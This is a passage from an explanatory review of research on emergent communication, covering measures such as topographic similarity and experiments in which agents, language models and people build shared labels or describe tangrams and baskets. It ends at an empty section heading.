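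Even a perfect code can score below 1 on topographic similarity. One reason is that *abc* and *bca* differ in all three positions, but only two edits turn the first into the second: deleting the *a* and adding it at the end. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) therefore divides a code's score by that of a perfect code for the same objects. Topographic similarity is still widely used, including in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which tries to find the meanings of invented signals automatically.

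### Agents that communicate about noise

The agents in these examples communicate about clear-cut attributes. With photographs, it is harder to know what a symbol describes. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt Lazaridou and colleagues' game and looked at how the networks represented the photographs internally.

They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience for comparing how two systems organise the same items. The researcher calculates the similarity of every pair of images within each system, then correlates the two lists of similarities. If the correlation is high, images that are close together in one system tend to be close together in the other. The method resembles topographic similarity, but it compares two sets of internal representations instead of meanings and signals. The two systems' vectors can differ in length because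 the researcher never compares them directly.

Bouchacourt and Baroni expected both agents' representations to stay close to the input from the image-recognition network, which already grouped similar objects together. In successful runs with identical photographs, the speaker's and listener's representations had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker's representations. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

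The researchers then gave the trained agents pairs of images made of random noise. Agents trained on identical photographs still picked the right image 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers swapped the target and the distractor, the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two images instead of naming what was in them.

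The agents' success on noise does not by itself prove that they ignored objects in photographs. Two people who know what a dog is could probably also communicate about noise, by saying which image is darker. The avocado example is better evidence because it concerns photographs. The purity scores do not contradict it, because objects in the same category often share colours and textures, so a code for low-level features would group some of them together.

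Changing the training can remove this shortcut. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents to pick a photograph out of 128. In some runs, they randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the photographs, so that the speaker and listener saw different versions of the target. These agents scored about 82% on new photographs and 0.8% on noise, which is chance level. Agents trained without these changes scored above 91% on photographs, but 43% or 85% on noise, depending on whether the two agents shared the part of the network that processed images. A researcher who tested only on photographs would have preferred the agents that relied on the shortcut.

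Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the analysis with a newer image network, DINOv2, and everyday photographs. Again, the agents' representations moved towards each other and away from the input, and the agents could communicate about noise. Topographic similarity also correlated strongly with how closely the two agents' representations agreed (*r* = 0.84). The researchers suggest that consistent, structured messages make it easier for the listener to match the speaker's representations. If so, high topographic similarity may partly reflect how well the agents have adapted to each other, and a researcher who changes the game and sees the score rise could easily misread the cause.

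Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added a penalty to the training that kept both agents' representations close to each other and to the input. Topographic similarity rose, and success on ordinary photographs stayed about the same. To see whether the codes had become more useful, they tested the agents on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". The penalty did not improve success on these pairs. The agents still did better than chance on them, but also on noise.

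This failure is stronger evidence about topographic similarity as a measure than about emergent communication in general. The agents had trained on fewer than a thousand photographs, which had not been chosen to teach relations between objects. But higher topographic similarity was supposed to indicate a more compositional code, and here it brought no benefit on a task designed to require one.

### Why a correct pick permits an arbitrary code

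*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that the problem comes partly from the game itself. The paper compared discrimination games, in which the listener picks the target from a set of candidates, with reconstruction games, in which the listener uses only the message to produce something as close to the target as possible.

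Their criterion is semantic consistency, which a code meets if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer to each other than two inputs chosen at random. If a code has fewer messages than inputs, some messages must cover several inputs, as the word "dog" does in English. The criterion requires only that these inputs have something in common.

Suppose the inputs are four sticks, 1, 2, 11 and 12 cm long, and the speaker has only two messages. A sensible code uses one message for the two short sticks and the other for the two long ones. An arbitrary code groups 1 with 12 and 2 with 11. In a discrimination game with one randomly drawn distractor, the distractor has the same message as the target half the time under either code. The listener has to guess in those cases and is always right in the rest, so both codes succeed 75% of the time.

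In a reconstruction game, the listener's best reply is the average length of the sticks that share the message. Under the sensible code, these averages are 1.5 and 11.5 cm, so every answer is off by 0.5 cm and the mean squared error is 0.25. Under the arbitrary code, both averages are 6.5 cm and the mean squared error is 25.25, the same as if the listener ignored the messages.

The general proof works the same way. With one distractor, the best codes minimise the chance that two random inputs share a message, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the messages. This sum depends only on how often the speaker uses each message, so inputs that share a message can be completely unrelated. In reconstruction, the best codes minimise the variation among inputs that share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent if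 the listener can learn any reply and at least one consistent code is available to the speaker.

In the experiments with pictures of coloured shapes, discrimination agents picked the right image out of 41 in 62% of rounds, compared with 32% for reconstruction agents. But the reconstruction agents' code was more orderly, with a topographic similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.09. Their inputs that shared a message also varied 48% less than they would if messages were assigned at random, compared with 18% less for the discrimination agents. So the discrimination agents' codes were less consistent, but not arbitrary in practice. With handwritten digits, the reconstruction agents also picked the right image more often, in 88% of rounds compared with 79%.

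In his thesis, Kouwenhoven considers this proof a likely explanation for his own agents' behaviour. However, the proof measures similarity of meaning by the distance between inputs, which is doubtful for raw pixels, and its main result assumes that distractors are drawn at random. Carefully chosen distractors can make an arbitrary code less successful than a sensible one. For example, if the listener always had to tell a short stick from a long one, the sensible code would succeed every time and the arbitrary one still only 75% of the time.

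### Whether the listener uses the message

In a reference game, a listener can usually beat chance only by using the message. When agents can also act on their surroundings, as in the cooperative foraging of *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a higher reward may come from better actions instead of better communication. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the other agent does.

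Researchers found that an agent's messages can predict its actions even when the other agent can't use them. In their games, two agents saw tables of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose actions at the same time. The researchers measured how much information a message gave about the sender's next action, which came to 0.202 in the smallest games. They then replaced each message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so that nobody could benefit from the original. The figure hardly changed, at 0.198.

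Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two became related even though the other agent wasn't using the messages. With separate networks for the two choices, the figure fell to 0.028. The messages would have been of little use to the other agent anyway, because it could predict its partner's action about as well from the payoffs.

To detect directly whether an agent is listening, Lowe and colleagues propose changing only the message it receives and measuring how much its choice of action changes. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. It was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. Switching off the messages after training is a less reliable test, because a network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input, even if it never got useful information from the messages.

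### From agent partners to human partners

Even two agents that listen to each other may not communicate well with people. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested this with GuessWhich, a game in which a questioner tries to identify a secret picture. The answerer was ALICE, an agent that could see the picture. A person read a short caption, asked ALICE nine questions in English, and then guessed until they found the picture.

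Both versions of ALICE had learned from conversations between people, but only the second had then practised with a questioner agent. The two agents were rewarded when the questioner identified the picture. Earlier research had found that this practice made pairs of agents much better at the game, but it made no significant difference when ALICE played with people. They needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the second, across 560 games.

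Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress between agents did not seem to predict progress with people. But their own comparison of different pairs suggests a narrower explanation. The table gives the average number of guesses, so lower is better:

| Questioner | ALICE without practice | ALICE with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Agent without practice | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Agent with practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

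Replacing the questioner agent with its practised version reduced the number of guesses by 0.6 to 0.9. Replacing ALICE with its practised version reduced it by 0.3 at most, even when the questioner was also an agent. Practice had mainly improved the questioner, which the people in this experiment never played with. The result still shows that a pair of agents can score better without each of them becoming a better partner. It is weaker evidence about whether people would have benefited from playing with the improved questioner.

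Those agents used English, but had learned it from a fairly small set of conversations. Today's language models have learned from far more English, and researchers no longer have to adjust the network to train them. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* improves the models' instructions while leaving the models unchanged. In simulations with pairs of language models, Kouwenhoven found that initially unstructured artificial languages became more structured over several rounds of the game, much as they do with people. But the models also tended to produce unnecessarily long labels and sometimes used one label for several meanings.

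A model that already knows English can also invent words that people partly understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to describe made-up flags. Fifteen people read its descriptions and tried to pick the right flag out of ten. In one condition, the model described the flag in up to five words of ordinary English. In another, it invented a concise language and described the flag in a single word. Neither the people nor the models that acted as listeners saw a dictionary for this language.

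| Listener | Ordinary English, up to five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

People did far better than chance with the invented words, probably because many were made from English words. In an example with real flags, GPT-4o used "Lionblade" for a lion holding a sword. But the gap between people and GPT-4o grew from 12 percentage points to 28. GPT-4o may have understood the invented words better than people did because it had the same training as the speaker. The other models' scores support this explanation. Qwen2-VL and Llama 4 Maverick scored 48% and 47% with the invented words, close to the human result, and Pixtral scored 24%.

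The experiment does not separate the effect of inventing words from the effect of using fewer words. To do so, Carmeli and colleagues would also have had to give people one-word descriptions in ordinary English. People also had no chance to learn the language, since they could not ask what a word meant or help choose it.

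## Experiments in which people and models build a vocabulary together

In a few experiments, people have helped invent the words instead of only interpreting them. Steels's *The Talking Heads experiment* describes an early one, an exhibition that ran from 1999 to 2001. Robotic agents built up a shared vocabulary by playing language games about physical scenes in front of them rather than pictures on a screen. The agents were programs that could move over the Internet between robot bodies in Antwerp, Paris, Tokyo and other cities. Visitors could teach the agents words, or learn the agents' words and use them in their own games, so both people and agents influenced the vocabulary. Because visitors came and went as they pleased, it is hard to separate their contribution from the agents'.

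The experiments with language models are more controlled. They borrow the method of Kirby and colleagues, who in a 2008 study passed an artificial language from one learner to the next. Some of those languages lost distinctions as they became easier to learn, so that a single word covered many meanings. In a 2015 study, Kirby's group also had learners use the words in a reference game. A compositional language satisfies both the pressure for simplicity that comes from learning and the pressure to distinguish meanings that comes from communication.

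### Nonsense words for coloured shapes

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, the 27 stimuli were groups of one, two or three identical shapes, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. Participants first studied random labels, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for 15 of the stimuli. They then played four rounds of a reference game. Each round had 30 turns, and each player named all 15 stimuli once. The speaker saw the target and typed either the label they had studied or a new one. The listener picked from four candidates. At the end, each player labelled all 27 stimuli, including the 12 that had not come up before.

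Thirty people formed 15 pairs, and another 15 people each played with Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024. The researchers compared both groups with 15 earlier simulations in which two copies of the model played together. They built the starting labels at random from a limited set of letters, which also kept people from typing English words. Players therefore could not succeed by recalling a word's known meaning.

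People found the labels hard to learn. After two rounds of study, they recognised the right label 47% of the time and could write it from memory only 10% of the time. Even so, pairs of people improved from 51.8% communicative success in the first round to 79.8% in the fourth, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Human-AI pairs reached 66.2%. Pairs of models began at about 70% and then stayed near 75%.

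The human-AI pairs were clearly communicating. Their scores had a standard deviation of 16.1 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points for 15 pairs. The 14-point gap between them and the pairs of people is less certain, because its margin of error is about 12 points.

Nine of the 15 people who played with Llama believed that their partner was a person. This is weak evidence that the model seemed human, because the researchers had told everyone that they were playing with a person. This belief made no significant difference to people's success.

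### Long labels and short ones

In the final vocabularies, pairs of people had a separate label for most stimuli, with a ratio of different labels to stimuli of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for pairs of models. People's labels were also shorter, and their word order varied more than that of pairs of models. For example, the part for colour might come before the part for shape in one label and after it in another. Labels from pairs of models had more homonymy than those from human-AI pairs, meaning that the same letter in the same position could stand for several attributes. A listener would then need to look at the candidates to work out which one the speaker meant.

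The vocabularies of human-AI pairs were closer to those of people than to those of models in length, variety and word order. Their topographic similarity was lower than that of model pairs, although higher topographic similarity went with more successful communication in all three groups. People also found their own solutions, and some marked number by repetition, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The researchers doubt that this is compositional, because it would not extend to large numbers, but it is completely regular for numbers up to three.

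In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), the labels of model pairs could be ambiguous even as they gained structure. In the most structured vocabulary, "su" usually meant one, "pepi" two and "pitite" three, and "ginu" stood for one of the shapes. Two of that shape were therefore "ginupepi", whether blue, orange or green. This vocabulary had only 15 different words for the 27 stimuli, mostly because it did not mark colour consistently.

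Kouwenhoven and colleagues also passed vocabularies down six chains of eight generations each. After a single generation, the model reproduced the labels far more accurately, as people do in such experiments. But communicative success did not improve, labels became significantly longer, and the ratio of distinct labels to stimuli fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Topographic similarity did not rise significantly either, even though the researchers always passed on the vocabulary of whichever player scored higher on it. They suggest that labels grew because the model's whole vocabulary fitted easily into the prompt, so it did not need short labels to save memory.

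### One turn as the model receives it

Llama 3 70B takes only text, so it never saw a shape. Kouwenhoven reproduces some of the prompts that it received while playing with people. In one turn as the speaker, it received an instruction to generate a word from which its partner could guess the meaning. Below this was a list of 14 stimuli, with the current label for each and a 1 or 0 for whether the last attempt to communicate about it had succeeded. The last line described the target and left its label blank. Part of the list, rearranged for easier reading, was as follows:

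| Shape | Colour | Number | Label | Last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange | 1 | go | 1 |
| 1 | orange | 2 | gofama | 1 |
| 1 | orange | 3 | gofamama | 1 |
| 2 | blue | 1 | kaka | 1 |
| 3 | blue | 1 | tego | 1 |
| 3 | green | 1 | tega | 1 |
| 3 | orange | 2 | tegoma | 0 |
| 1 | blue | 1 | (blank) | |

Llama filled the blank with "goa", and the person picked the right stimulus. The word was new, but a person could make a good guess at its meaning because every label for the first shape began with "go" and only labels for single shapes were this short. The program then stored "goa" as the label for that stimulus.

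When the person was the speaker, the program added their word to the end of a similar list. It then completed the line with each of the four candidates and counted the one to which Llama assigned the highest probability as Llama's choice. The researchers used this method because language models are inconsistent at answering multiple-choice questions, but it also prevented Llama from asking a question or signaling uncertainty.

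In one such turn, the person typed "tegama" for two green shapes of the third kind. Llama's label for them had been "tegoma", which it also used for two orange ones. The person had apparently taken "tega", the label for one green shape, and added the "ma" that often marked two. Unlike Llama's label, the new word distinguished green from orange, and Llama picked correctly.

*Shaping Shared Languages* concludes that the model was the more flexible partner, since the shared vocabularies ended up more like those of people. The "tegama" turn fits a different explanation, in which people make most of the useful changes and the model continues whatever pattern is in its list. One turn is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Researchers could test them by giving both Llama and people a scripted partner with unusual habits, such as using very long labels, and measuring how quickly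 each adopted them. Under either explanation, Llama's adaptation was temporary. Kouwenhoven points out that its parameters never changed, so it would have started the next game without anything it had learned in this one.

### Clues in the prompt

The program left the target's line out of the list so that Llama could not look up the label. The distractors came from the same 15 stimuli, and their lines stayed in, so when Llama was the listener, the target was always the only candidate missing from the list. With this unintended clue, a system could score 100% on these turns by choosing the missing candidate, without using the person's word.

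I know of no evidence that Llama used the clue. In simulations with the same kind of list, pairs of the smaller model OLMo-2 7B succeeded only about 30% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so the clue does not guarantee success. But the researchers could easily have removed it by leaving out the lines for all four candidates. Turns in which Llama was the speaker don't have this problem, because people did not see the list. The success rate on those turns alone would be better evidence than the average across both roles.

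Leaving out the target's line may also help explain why the vocabularies became more structured. Llama had to name a stimulus again without seeing its previous label, so it had to work from the labels of similar stimuli. The program then replaced the old label with the new one. Repeating this could make labels for similar stimuli more alike even if nobody needed to understand them. Researchers could test this by running the same updates without a listener and measuring how much structure developed.

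The text format also helped Llama by giving it shape, colour and number as separate items, written in ordinary English words and digits. In addition, Llama breaks a nonsense label into tokens, the chunks of text that it processes. The researchers acknowledge that it then only has to match chunks to attributes, which this kind of network is designed to do, but they reply that it still has to match them correctly. This is a fair defence of the claim that Llama can learn the vocabulary. It is less helpful for comparing Llama with people, because they had to find the parts of each label for themselves and remember them.

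### Which kind of grounding the game supports

*Shaping Shared Languages* calls the resulting vocabularies "referentially grounded", arguing that successful communication requires some form of referential grounding. The paper cites Clark and Brennan for this, but they wrote about conversational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, use "referential grounding" to mean the connection between a representation and something in the world.

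The experiment provides little evidence of that connection, because Llama received the shapes only as the digits 1, 2 and 3 and so could not have learned what any of them looked like. If the researchers had swapped the pictures of shapes 1 and 2 on people's screens before the experiment began, Llama's starting list would have been the same, and the pairs could have done just as well.

Colour and number are different, because Llama had already learned the word "blue" and the digit 2. In Harnad's account, a new word can inherit symbol grounding from words that already have it, as "zebra" can from "horse" and "stripes". If Llama's "blue" has symbol grounding, "goa" might inherit some of it. But that grounding would have come from Llama's training, and the game did not test whether "blue" had any.

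The evidence for conversational grounding is better, although the process was very limited. Players presented labels, found out whether they worked and changed them, producing a vocabulary good enough for many turns of the game. But they could not ask about a label or repair a misunderstanding before the listener chose, and Llama's only record of what its partner had understood was a 1 or 0 beside each stimulus. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people and Llama coordinated their use of new labels. That counts as understanding on the pragmatic view the researchers favour, but it is not enough to show symbol grounding.

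### How much a pair has to share

A pair can also do quite well in this game without labels for all three attributes. The researchers chose the 15 stimuli so that each shape, colour and number came up equally often, or five times each. Suppose a pair has words for shape only, and the three distractors are a random selection from the other 14 stimuli. Four of those 14 have the same shape as the target. Out of 364 possible sets of three distractors, 120 contain no stimulus of that shape, 180 contain one, 60 contain two and 4 contain three. The listener has to guess among the candidates that fit, so the success rate is

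(120 + 180/2 + 60/3 + 4/4) / 364 = 231/364, or about 63%.

The human-AI pairs achieved 66.2%, barely higher than this. Words for shape and number, but not colour, would do better still, giving about 86% with the 15 stimuli from the most structured model vocabulary. That is more than pairs of people achieved with words of any kind.

The pairs may not have used such a code. An unreliable code for all three attributes could produce the same score. But the list Llama had when it produced "goa" does look like a code for shape and number that often leaves out colour. For example, "gofamama" stood for three of the first shape in both orange and green. The overall score cannot show how many distinctions a pair shared.

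The distractors would be better if one differed from the target only in shape, another only in colour and the third only in number. A pair with words for shape alone could then exclude one distractor but would have to guess among the remaining three candidates, so it would succeed only a third of the time. This would also put more pressure on Llama to give different stimuli different labels. In the original game, the speaker did not see the distractors, and an ambiguous label caused trouble only when two stimuli that shared it happened to appear together.

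Players also all began with labels from the same starting vocabulary, so they did not have to create one from nothing. This makes the task easier than Lewis's signalling game, in which signals start without any meaning. In another experiment in Kouwenhoven's thesis, 23 pairs of people had to communicate without any conventional way to send a message, and only 11 pairs developed a robust system. Those conditions would be a much harder test for a person and a model.

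Another limitation is the narrow range of possible meanings. *Private Etymology* (2026) points out that experiments on new communication systems usually restrict meanings to a particular task, a predefined set of targets or the need to identify an external object. With only 27 stimuli, players never have to decide what a word would cover outside the set, such as whether "blue" in the new vocabulary includes turquoise.

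*Math Takes Two* (2026) has players communicate about pictures and tests them on numbers they have not seen before. Two people first develop a symbolic language by exploring a set of images together. They then practise with feedback, as the speaker sends a string of symbols and the listener chooses an image. In the last ten trials, they get no feedback and have to communicate about new objects and quantities. A vocabulary with a separate word for each familiar number would fail here, but one that marked number by repetition could still work. The benchmark scores people and models separately, so it does not test whether a person and a model can build such a language together.

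### Partners who see different things

*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) gave a person and an artificial agent different information about the same objects, whereas Llama and its human partners had the same three attributes to talk about. The objects were ten notched circles that varied in colour, size and the angle of the notch. People saw them in greyscale, so they knew how light each circle was but not its hue. The agent, a small statistical model rather than a language model, received three numbers for the colour but no information about size or angle.

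The pair had to sort the circles into three categories, which they called A, B and C. One player proposed a name for a circle, and the other accepted or rejected it. They went through all ten circles in each of 20 rounds, making 200 proposals in total. Both players always knew which circle the name was for, an assumption that *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) calls joint attention. The listener therefore never has to use a name to find an object, so the game tests whether players can agree on how to sort things, but not whether they can refer to them.

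The main version of the agent decided whether to accept a name by comparing it with the current one. Suppose the agent has put a circle in its own category 2, and currently calls it A. The agent works out how likely category 2 would be for a circle named A, and how likely it would be for a circle with the proposed name, B. It accepts B with probability

r = min(1, P(category 2 | B) / P(category 2 | A)).

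If these two likelihoods are 0.3 for B and 0.6 for A, the agent accepts B half the time. If B fits at least as well as A, the agent always accepts it. In theory, when both players follow this rule, their names come to reflect the information both have, although neither sees what the other sees.

Okumura and colleagues compared this selective agent with one that accepted every name and one that rejected every name. After they excluded participants who were inactive or had not followed the instructions, 69 people remained. The table shows two measures of the agent's names. Accuracy measures how well the names match the true categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement measures how much they overlap, from 0 to 1, with the names a model would give if it had both players' information.

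| Agent | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 26 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Accepts everything | 20 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Rejects everything | 23 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The clearest result is that the selective agent reached much higher agreement than the agent that rejected everything. This was almost inevitable, because an agent that never accepts a name cannot learn from its partner's names. The selective agent's accuracy also rose, but much of that improvement may have come from its own information, since the agent that rejected everything improved from −0.06 to 0.40 without accepting any help.

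In the more informative comparison, the selective agent scored higher on both measures than the agent that accepted everything, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not show that selective acceptance works better than accepting everything the person proposes, as Okumura and colleagues acknowledge. The groups were also too small to establish that the two work equally well.

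People also gained less than the agent, which clearly used what they knew. With the selective agent, the accuracy of people's own categories rose only from 0.44 to 0.49, and their final scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, so there is little evidence that they learned much from the agent.

People were still more likely to accept a name when the selective rule favored accepting it. Okumura and colleagues estimated the probability that each person would have accepted a name under this rule. People accepted about 20% of names when that probability was 0 and about 85% when it was 1. In an earlier study of pairs of people, *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) rejected the hypothesis that people accept a partner's names at a constant rate. These results don't establish that people follow the rule itself,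 since anyone who prefers names that fit what they see would behave similarly.

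## Experiments in which people and models describe objects that have no names

The players in *Shaping Shared Languages* had to use nonsense words. In experiments with newer models, researchers have mostly let players write ordinary English and made the objects unfamiliar instead. The person and the model already share a large vocabulary, and the experiment tests whether they can agree on which words to use for a particular object.

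### Why tangrams and baskets

If the target were a photograph of a dog, the speaker could say "dog" and the listener would probably know what to pick. Tangrams have no standard names, so the pair has to construct a description, and two people who see the same silhouette often describe it very differently, as *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out. The task is hard enough to leave room for improvement. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, cites games with twelve tangrams in which human listeners who picked without replying were right 77% of the time in the first round, compared with 8% for guessing.

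Baskets are easier than tangrams to describe by their features. Handles, lids and colours have familiar names, so a careful list can single out one basket. Tangrams all consist of the same seven pieces, so listing triangles and squares is less helpful, and people usually compare them to something familiar instead.

A score well above chance on tangrams is, by itself, weak evidence of shared understanding. Bingham wrote a program that searches the web for images matching the main words of a description, then compares their shapes with the tangrams using an older geometric method with no trained neural network. The program did about as well as the best of six image-matching models, which picked the right figure 39% of the time. Words like "skater" evidently carry some information about a shape even if people haven't agreed on which figure they refer to. Changes in a pair's success and wording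 as they play are more informative.

### Fifty turns with ten tangrams

In Jones and colleagues' October 2025 experiment with GPT-5, the two players swapped roles after every turn. The speaker sent a description, the listener picked one of ten tangrams, and both then saw the target and the listener's choice. Each figure was the target once in each of five blocks, for a total of 50 turns. The researchers kept data from 109 undergraduates, who did not know whether their partner was a person. Those who played with GPT-5 had to wait for a random time while the program simulated a search for a partner. GPT-5 received the same instructions as people, plus some formatting rules.

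| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block | Lexical overlap, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | 30 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | about 0.86 |

Pairs of people behaved much as in the 1986 experiment, shortening their descriptions from 20 words to 6. The human-AI pairs also improved, but at the end they still performed worse than pairs of people had at the start.

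Two copies of GPT-5 did almost as badly at first as a person paired with GPT-5, but by the second block they scored 86%. Shared training had therefore not made GPT-5's first descriptions clear to another copy, and the copies must have learned something during the game. Jones and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can form conventions, and that the ability to do so belongs to a pair of players rather than to either one alone.

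Matching repeated wording could be a less demanding explanation of the 99%. A language model can reread every earlier description in its prompt, so if the speaker repeats a long description almost word for word, the listener only has to find the earlier occurrence and pick the figure that the feedback linked to it. This was easy when GPT-5 was paired with a copy of itself, but human partners changed and shortened their wording. Rewording the speaker's descriptions in the last block would test this explanation. Two players who had come to see a figure in the same way should still succeed, but a listener who relied on repetition should do worse.

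People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into analogies, such as "the ice skater", geometric descriptions, and mixtures of the two:

| Pair | Analogy | Geometry | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Person and GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 5% | 38% | 57% |

Since the players took turns as speaker, half the descriptions in the middle row came from people. If people and GPT-5 had each kept their usual habits, about 37% of the descriptions would have been analogies, halfway between 68% and 5%. The actual figure was 24%. People must therefore have used analogies in at most 43% of their descriptions, unless GPT-5 used even fewer than it did with its own copy. This means people moved towards the model's style. They also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to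 other people. Adapting may not have helped, because people who describe the objects as triangles and squares give up analogies, which work best between people.

Players generally reused more of a description's wording the next time if it had succeeded than if it had failed. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, success made no significant difference. This result bears on whether GPT-5 kept track of what its partner had understood, and is roughly the opposite of a conceptual pact, in which partners keep a description because it has worked. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect of success did appear when the researchers changed the prompt.

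### A prompt for sounding human

In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the problem was only style. They gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt that told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description could start as a leaping dancer with a diamond head, a raised arm and several other details, and end as "leaping dancer". Another 142 people took part. The researchers kept 32 sessions between two people, 39 with GPT-5 under its original prompt and 39 with GPT-5 under the humanlike prompt.

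With the new prompt, human-AI pairs wrote messages no longer than those of pairs of people, and 53% of their descriptions were analogies. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt (p = 0.04), but accuracy and lexical overlap both remained far below the levels in pairs of people. Long messages and geometric descriptions therefore did not fully explain why human-AI pairs did worse.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need compatible ways of interpreting the figures. Two players may both favour analogies and still disagree about which figure looks more like a dancer. The prompt may also have caused failures, because it told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions over the game. A speaker who shortens a description without waiting for the listener to accept it may drop a detail the listener was relying on.

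With the humanlike prompt, two copies of GPT-5 wrote short messages and achieved very high accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompt using games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled human ones. They had not tuned the prompt on games with people, and GPT-5 did less well in those games.

### Twelve baskets and free conversation

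The basket study by Zeng and colleagues, published in January 2026, allowed much more conversation. The speaker had 12 baskets in a fixed order and described them one at a time. The listener had the same baskets plus a few extra ones, and had to pick out the speaker's 12 and put them in the same order. Either player could write as many messages as they liked. The players kept the same roles for four rounds and reviewed the results after each one. A listener guessing at random would place the first basket correctly about 6% of the time.

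The researchers recruited people online and told them that their partner might be a person or an AI. They used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so that it would reply about as quickly as people expect in a chat. In all, 89 pairs finished:

| Speaker | Listener | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
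| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | below 80% | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Pairs of people ended above 90% and needed fewer words and turns as they went on. One pair struggled to tell two similar baskets apart, and in a later round the speaker needed only to say "the one we worked hard on last time". Nobody outside the pair could have used that description, so it is unusually direct evidence of common ground.

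Accuracy for pairs of GPT-5.2 players fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. The listener typically repeated the whole description and asked for confirmation, even when there was no doubt. When a person described baskets to GPT-5.2, these exchanges made the game even longer. These pairs used more words and turns than any other kind, and their accuracy started low and stayed low.

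The worst decline, 15.3 points per round or about 46 points over the game, came when GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person. This was partly because GPT-5.2 kept introducing new wording in later rounds, so the listener could not rely on what had worked before. It also began to describe the wrong baskets. In one game, a person asked several good questions about a bucket-shaped basket with a dark handle, and placed it correctly in the first two rounds. When it came up in the third round, GPT-5.2 instead described a basket shaped like a cat's head. The person placed that one, and the program counted an error. In the fourth round, GPT-5.2 described a basket that the person had already placed. The person pointed this out, and GPT-5.2 replied that in that case the placement was correct.

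In the cat example, the person understood the description perfectly and the players agreed on what the words meant, but GPT-5.2 had lost track of which picture it was on. More conversational grounding would not have helped unless the person could have seen GPT-5.2's pictures. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects at least two problems, poor adaptation to the listener and poor tracking of the pictures, and the score alone cannot separate them.

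### Other models and more reasoning

Zeng and colleagues also ran games between models under other conditions, with at most two games for each. With GPT-5.2's reasoning set to low, medium and high, fourth-round accuracy was 92%, 92% and 100%. The researchers stress that accuracy did not rise steadily, but it did not fall steadily either, and all three results were better than the 77% in the main experiment. This suggests that switching off reasoning caused some of the decline, but the evidence is weak because there were very few games and one basket is worth 8.3 percentage points.

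Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% whichever of them was the speaker. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 25% or 33% in the first round, depending on their roles, and 8% or 63% in the last. These results fit the idea that two copies of one model communicate well partly because they are alike. However, human strangers, who share no training, get 80% of these baskets right on their first attempt. A score of 25% is so low for two capable models that some of the errors may have come from the procedure, such as keeping track of numbered positions, rather than from the descriptions.

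### Why the two studies disagreed about pairs of models

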